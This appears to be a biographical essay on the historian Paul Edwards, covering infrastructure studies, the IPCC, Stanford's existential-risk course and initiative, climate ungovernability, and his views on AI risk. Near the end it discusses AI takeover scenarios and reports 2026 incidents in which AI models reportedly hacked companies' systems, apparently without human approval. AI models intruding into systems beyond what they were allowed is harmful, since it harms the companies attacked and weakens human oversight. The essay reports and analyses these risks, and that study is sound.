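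In September 2006 he and three colleagues, Steven Jackson, Geoffrey Bowker and Cory Knobel, brought more than thirty historians, social scientists, researchers and programmers to Michigan for three days. The National Science Foundation was funding "cyberinfrastructure", meaning shared computing and data systems for scientists, and wanted to learn from the history of railways, power grids and telephones. *Report of a Workshop on "History & Theory of Infrastructure"* (2007) describes a common pattern. Someone designs a successful system, others copy and vary it, and the rival systems become an infrastructure only when people build "gateways" that let them work together. Weather observation followed this pattern, moving from separate national services to loose international networks and then, in the 1960s, to the World Weather Watch, which joined ground stations and satellites in one global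 system.

Nobody builds an infrastructure from a blueprint. Early choices limit later ones, and the 2007 report warns that there are always losers as well as winners. Machines also depend on how people already work. The historian JoAnne Yates told the workshop how insurance companies became the first commercial users of punched-card tabulators. The companies could use the machines only because they had already reorganised their offices around simpler inventions such as carbon paper and the manila folder. Infrastructures take decades to grow, which was an awkward lesson for the foundation because it made short-term grants.

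A second workshop led to a 2013 report, *Knowledge Infrastructures*, which Edwards wrote with Jackson, Bowker, the information scientist Christine Borgman and others. The report looked beyond laboratories to the web, social media and Wikipedia. The group argued that these developments speed up the flow of knowledge and also shift authority from some people and institutions to others. They made studying who gains and who loses a central task for research.

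By then private companies were running many of the systems everyone relied on. Jean-Christophe Plantin, Carl Lagoze, Edwards and Christian Sandvig examined this in a 2016 paper on Google and Facebook. Scholars had usually studied infrastructures, such as roads and power grids, separately from platforms, which a company controls and lets others build on. Edwards and his co-authors found that the two were merging. Platforms were becoming as widespread and hard to avoid as public utilities, while existing infrastructures were being rebuilt on the platform model.

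Edwards doubted that new giants such as Facebook would last as long as the old utilities. He told Monea that Facebook "could easily fade away and die in another 5 or 10 years", and his later publications include a chapter called "Platforms are Fast (but Fragile) Infrastructures". Facebook has lasted at least five years since then. Edwards tells his students that nobody can write very good history of anything less than 20 years old.

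Edwards studied infrastructure in South Africa under apartheid, when the government used it to keep races apart. In a 2010 article, he and Gabrielle Hecht compared the state's nuclear programme with its computers. They argued that nuclear technology helped white leaders assert a national identity, whereas computers helped the state fix people's social identities, above all by race. Foreign governments and activists tried to cut off the supply of both. In a 2007 article, Edwards and R. Kelly Garrett examined how the African National Congress, then a banned movement, used an encrypted computer network to communicate with its agents inside the country.

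Bowker also co-edited the MIT Press series *Infrastructures* with Edwards before Vertesi did. The series includes *A Vast Machine* and books on standards and spam. The title of another early book in the series, the media historian Lisa Gitelman's edited collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), could almost be a summary of Edwards's argument about climate.

### Studying the IPCC, then joining it

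Edwards learned much of his climate science from Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist who gave him what he calls "an intensive multi-year tutorial". The two then studied how the IPCC checks its own work. After the panel's second assessment, in 1995, critics accused one chapter's authors of improperly removing expressions of doubt late in the process. Edwards's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1997 article whose title repeats the critics' phrase, "scientific cleansing". He and Schneider concluded that the authors had followed the panel's rules, which required them to revise the text in response to comments. They saw peer review more as a way for a scientific community to govern itself than as a guarantee of truth. Their judgement was not wholly an outside one, because Schneider was a prominent climate scientist with a stake in the outcome.

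A fuller version appeared in *Changing the Atmosphere* (2001), a collection Edwards edited with Clark Miller on how expert knowledge of the climate and international politics have shaped each other. Edwards later called part of this process "infrastructural globalism". To collect weather data from everywhere, countries had to create bodies such as the WMO, and working through those bodies accustomed people to thinking of the Earth as a single system. In his view, the IPCC brings "controversy within consensus" by setting out the full range of expert opinion rather than suppressing disagreement. Mainstream scientists have even checked and adopted the most significant results of amateurs who audit climate data on their blogs.

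He told Monea that he worried about being "captured" by the scientists' point of view, "because I like them". Two years after that interview appeared, he became a lead author of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report and worked on its opening chapter, which explains the report's framing and methods. Stanford FSI's *Building Climate Knowledge Infrastructures* quotes the IPCC's description of the report as combining evidence from ancient climates, observations, the study of physical processes, and simulations. That is much closer to the variety of evidence Oreskes had asked for than the two strands he followed in *A Vast Machine*.

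## Why did he turn to existential risk, and what does he say about climate and AI?

Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who studies infectious diseases, emailed Edwards soon after Stanford hired him, while he was still in Ann Arbor. The two had never met, and Luby asked whether he would teach "a course on preventing human extinction". Edwards agreed immediately, as he recalled in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). He told a reporter that he considers himself "an apocalypse guy". He already knew two of the dangers well, having worked on climate change for about 30 years and, before that, on computers in nuclear war.

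### The extinction course

Luby and Edwards first taught Preventing Human Extinction to Stanford freshmen in the spring of 2019. They expected 40 students and got almost 100, according to Stanford News. The course covered nuclear war, pandemics, environmental destruction (above all climate change) and artificial intelligence. In their syllabus for the course's second year, they promised "plausible scenarios" for extinction or near-extinction within 100 years (Edwards and Luby, 2020).

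Edwards gave two lectures each on nuclear war and the environment, and Luby gave two each on pandemics and AI. For the nuclear lectures, students read a timeline of occasions when nuclear war almost started by accident. They also played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Edwards organised the environmental lectures around "planetary boundaries", the limits beyond which human interference with systems such as the climate, fresh water and the oceans becomes dangerous.

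Luby's readings on AI included articles on killer robots and on China's plans for the technology. They also included chapters of *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, which contain a story about an AI that takes over the world. Luby warned that people might have little chance to learn from experience with a machine far more intelligent than themselves.

These lectures took up less than half of the term, and much of the rest covered why people find such dangers hard to think about. One reason is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Few people can picture a nuclear winter, so the instructors assigned fiction as well as research, including Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains". In one lecture Luby asked whether it matters if humanity dies out sooner rather than later. Students worked all term on a single paper, starting with an annotated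 bibliography, and reviewed one another's work.

Edwards said that he and Luby always discussed solutions when they discussed a problem. They taught students to distrust "silver bullets" and look for "silver buckshot", meaning many partial remedies. In his lectures on complex systems, Edwards called for measures that are "easy to pull, hard to reverse", an idea that became important in his later work on climate.

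The second year's classes took place on Zoom because of COVID-19, but the instructors did not consider the pandemic an existential threat. They thought an engineered disease was more likely to become one. For Luby, a disaster short of extinction would count as existential only if people lost all their art and scientific understanding and became largely illiterate, with "no hope of recovery".

### The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

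The size of the class surprised its teachers and attracted a donor. In December 2019, Open Philanthropy, a charitable organisation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave Stanford $250,000 to add student research and a speaker series to the teaching, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Luby and Edwards launched SERI on May 15, 2020.

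Their partners were the STS programme, CISAC, Stanford Global Health and the university's effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out, from evidence and calculation, how to do the most good, and many of them give high priority to preventing human extinction. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, president of the student group, helped design SERI. In its first summer, SERI offered undergraduates $7,500 stipends for research projects. Open Philanthropy provided enough money for 10 to 20 projects. The Stanford Daily reported that funding every proposal would have cost millions of dollars.

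The largest grant, $1.5 million over two years, came in January 2021, eight months after the launch, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Open Philanthropy listed fellowships, research, career development, speakers and "faculty support" among the grant's purposes. That March, Open Philanthropy added $210,000 for summer stipends, paid through a separate organisation in Berkeley, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. By June 2022 two smaller donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($125,000) and Effective Altruism Funds ($60,000), had also contributed, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

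Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts paid for his work there. In *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors from about 2021, Founders Pledge suggested $100,000 a year towards his salary and the same amount for a postdoctoral researcher. Founders Pledge hoped the initiative would help turn students into experts on existential risks, but admitted that the effect would be slow and hard to measure.

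SERI held its first conference in April 2021, with speakers including Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START nuclear arms treaty. For the third, in 2023, the organisers sought out historians, philosophers and social scientists because critics had called the field's foundations too narrow. *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* (Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards, 2023) collects the papers from that conference, many of which are about "cascading" risks, disasters that set off or worsen one another.

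Edwards described one example in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a discussion of the conference. Florian Jehn, a researcher on food supply after global disasters, asked how protecting the environment today might affect the survivors of a nuclear war. Jehn noted that slowing global warming could make a nuclear winter colder. Nitrogen from today's overuse of fertiliser, which environmentalists want to reduce, might help survivors grow food when factories could no longer make fertiliser.

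SERI has continued since Edwards retired. It again offered to fund ten-week student projects in summer 2026, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* (2026). The programme in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) lists Luby among the closing speakers and does not mention Edwards.

### "Is Climate Change Ungovernable?"

Edwards presented his own paper, *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, at the 2023 conference. In it he concluded that the present system of climate governance will probably fail to prevent catastrophic warming. He developed the argument in talks over the next year and published a revised version in the *London Review of International Law* in November 2024.

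The argument starts with climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The IPCC's 2021 report put it at 2.5 to 4°C, with values up to 5°C less likely but possible. If carbon dioxide stayed for centuries at one and a half times its pre-industrial level, roughly where it is now, it would in the standard approximation cause a little under 60% of the warming from a doubling. That is about 1.5°C if the sensitivity is 2.5°C, but 2.9°C if it is 5°C. A country could therefore keep all its promises and still get nearly twice the warming it had planned for.

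Tipping points could make matters worse. Legal Planet's *Earth system tipping events now seem inevitable* (2024) defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself until the system settles into a different state. A rainforest might turn into grassland, for example, or an ice sheet might melt completely. Such changes are practically irreversible. In an April 2024 talk, Edwards planned to present evidence that the world had already crossed several tipping points. He also warned that models of how tipping points might trigger one another suggest that scientists have probably underestimated the total damage, according to CISAC's *Is Climate Change an Existential Risk?* (2024).

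Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target for cutting emissions. Edwards says that if climate sensitivity is high, the pledges made by 2023 would not be enough even if countries kept all of them. He also thinks it likely that some large emitters will abandon their policies, because governments can always reverse a policy and some already have. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement for the second time, which fits Edwards's prediction but does not show how often other large emitters will do the same.

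Edwards names three kinds of governance failure. He calls the Paris system "incantatory ungovernance" because countries repeat phrases such as "net zero" instead of setting concrete goals and penalties. Other scholars had already described the system as incantatory. "De-governance" is the loss of existing rules, when a country leaves a treaty or a government repeals or fails to enforce a law. "Anti-governance" is deliberate resistance, including denial of climate science and "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment.

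He also thinks people pay too much attention to international agreements. A wind farm might need a national subsidy, state approval for its power line and a county building permit, and any of the three governments could stop it. But having many levels of government can also help, because a state or city may keep its climate policy when the national government drops its own.

Fossil-fuel infrastructure makes all of this harder to change. In a 2020 lecture, Edwards spoke of the "temporal commitments" that come with infrastructure (*Paul Edwards on Infrastructure, Time, and Risk in Climate Science and Politics*, Inhabiting the Anthropocene). A gas power station that opens this year and runs for 40 years commits its owners, workers and customers to burning gas into the 2060s, and the carbon dioxide will affect the climate for far longer.

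Edwards expects artificial intelligence and social media to strengthen climate denial. In the 2023 paper, he wrote that they "can, and probably will" do so, and in the discussion CISAC published after the conference, he said this was already happening. He offered no measurements in that discussion, and he did not mention AI in his summary of the 2024 version. The argument doesn't depend on this claim, since denial was common long before chatbots.

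The past policy reversals and the long lives of power stations and pipelines are well documented. Scientists don't know precisely how sensitive the climate is, and Edwards reasons mostly from the high end of the range. That is sensible when the worst outcomes are so bad, but it means the danger he describes depends on sensitivity being high. In the autumn of 2024 he said that if sensitivity is at the high end or above, existing governance will fail to prevent warming of "3°C or even much more", according to WISER's *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* (2024). The 2023 paper concludes, without that condition, that the chances of failure are "high". That conclusion also depends on his judgement of how future governments will behave, which climate models can't predict.

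His timescale has changed too. In 2023 he wrote about civilization-threatening climate change within two or three centuries, and in April 2024 about the coming century. *Is climate change ungovernable?* (Edwards, 2024) refers to "potentially catastrophic outcomes within the next few decades". These statements need not conflict, because a catastrophe can fall well short of ending civilization. But 3°C of warming is far from the permanent collapse that Luby described to his students. Edwards called civilization-threatening change "a genuine possibility" in 2024. He has given much more evidence that governments may fail to stop dangerous warming than that civilization could not recover from it.

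Other climate researchers object to the emphasis on tipping points. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2024) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the idea oversimplifies how natural and human systems change. They also argue that such uncertain, abstract thresholds are poor policy goals and do little to make people act. This is a fair criticism of how Edwards presents the danger, but his proposed remedy doesn't depend on knowing where the thresholds are.

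For Edwards, that remedy is construction. He concludes that "the most effective climate 'policy' is infrastructural change", and he takes hope from the progress of renewable energy. A new government would find it much harder to get rid of solar farms, power lines and electric cars that millions of people already use than to cancel an emissions target. The inertia that now protects fossil fuels would then protect their replacements. This is the kind of measure he had asked his students to look for, though construction still depends on permits and investment that governments can block.

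### His views on AI

Edwards gave his fullest account of AI risk in a July 2023 *Washington Post* article about AI safety groups at universities. When he began teaching the extinction course, he expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He called these problems "ultraserious". Some students were more interested in whether an AI as intelligent as people might destroy humanity. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine pursues a harmless goal, such as making paper clips, so single-mindedly that it causes human extinction.

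When asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, Edwards answered, "Not happening", because there were "too many humans in the loop" and would be "for 20 or 30 years". He considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI. Even so, ChatGPT and the rapid release of other models had persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety. He noted that a new postdoctoral fellow in the computer science department would teach AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. He emphasised that this would be "a regular Stanford class", with no students or outside experts teaching it.

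He was more critical of how the movement produced its ideas. Many members published on online forums and revised their work in response to comments. Edwards liked the readable writing and saw that the comments worked as a kind of peer review, but he said the forums bypassed experts and created "an alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Some organisers did keep their distance from sceptical academics. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded a Stanford student group on AI alignment, wrote in 2022 that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

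Edwards had been kinder to amateurs who checked climate data on their blogs, perhaps because climate scientists could test their findings against temperature records. Nobody could run a comparable test on a superintelligence that did not yet exist.

Luby took the danger more seriously. He rearranged his AI lectures to help students see the risks as imminent, and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid", meaning accept everything effective altruists believe, to have real concerns. So the two directors of SERI disagreed publicly about one of the four dangers it studied. Open Philanthropy had by then spent nearly half a billion dollars preparing people to work against rogue AI, but Edwards rejected the scenario, evidently undeterred by this funding.

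Other critics went further than he did. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, said that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other researchers argued that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. The investor Marc Andreessen worried instead that exaggerated fears would slow the technology down.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that present harms deserve a strong response but have the same cause as future ones, which is that AI systems do not do what their programmers intended. He said the foundation had funded work on the more speculative dangers partly because few others would, and compared this to its work on pandemics, which had also seemed theoretical before the coronavirus. Levine's point about causes fits a biased mortgage program but not most of what Edwards called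 ultraserious, since a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon can do terrible harm while working exactly as intended.

### The 20-to-30-year forecast in 2026

Edwards's forecast runs until at least 2043, so it is too early to judge, but the reason he gave for it already looks weaker. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without needing approval for each step.

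Some AI models have also reportedly broken into real companies' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were reported to have attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most notable of the cybersecurity incidents behind a wave of warnings, beginning in September, that machines would go rogue and might destroy humanity. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

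If nobody approved these intrusions, humans were present but not in the loop when the decisions were made. Such incidents count against relying on human supervision as a safeguard, but they don't show that a takeover is possible, because entering a company's systems is very different from controlling every computer needed to end humanity. Hattiangadi and colleagues knew of these incidents and still called claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious. Like Edwards, they saw a greater danger elsewhere, in their case in the reckless expansion of computing as companies race to match human intelligence.

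Edwards does not seem to have spoken publicly about an AI takeover since 2023. His latest known statement on AI is the abstract of a talk at the Politecnico di Torino on May 7, 2026, about AI in war, the subject he began with in the 1980s. He planned to discuss data quality, accuracy and human judgement in AI-assisted weapons, and the "ever-shrinking decision times" that come with faster, stealthier weapons. Shorter decision times are a problem for his own forecast, because a person who has only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is in the loop but can do little to check it.
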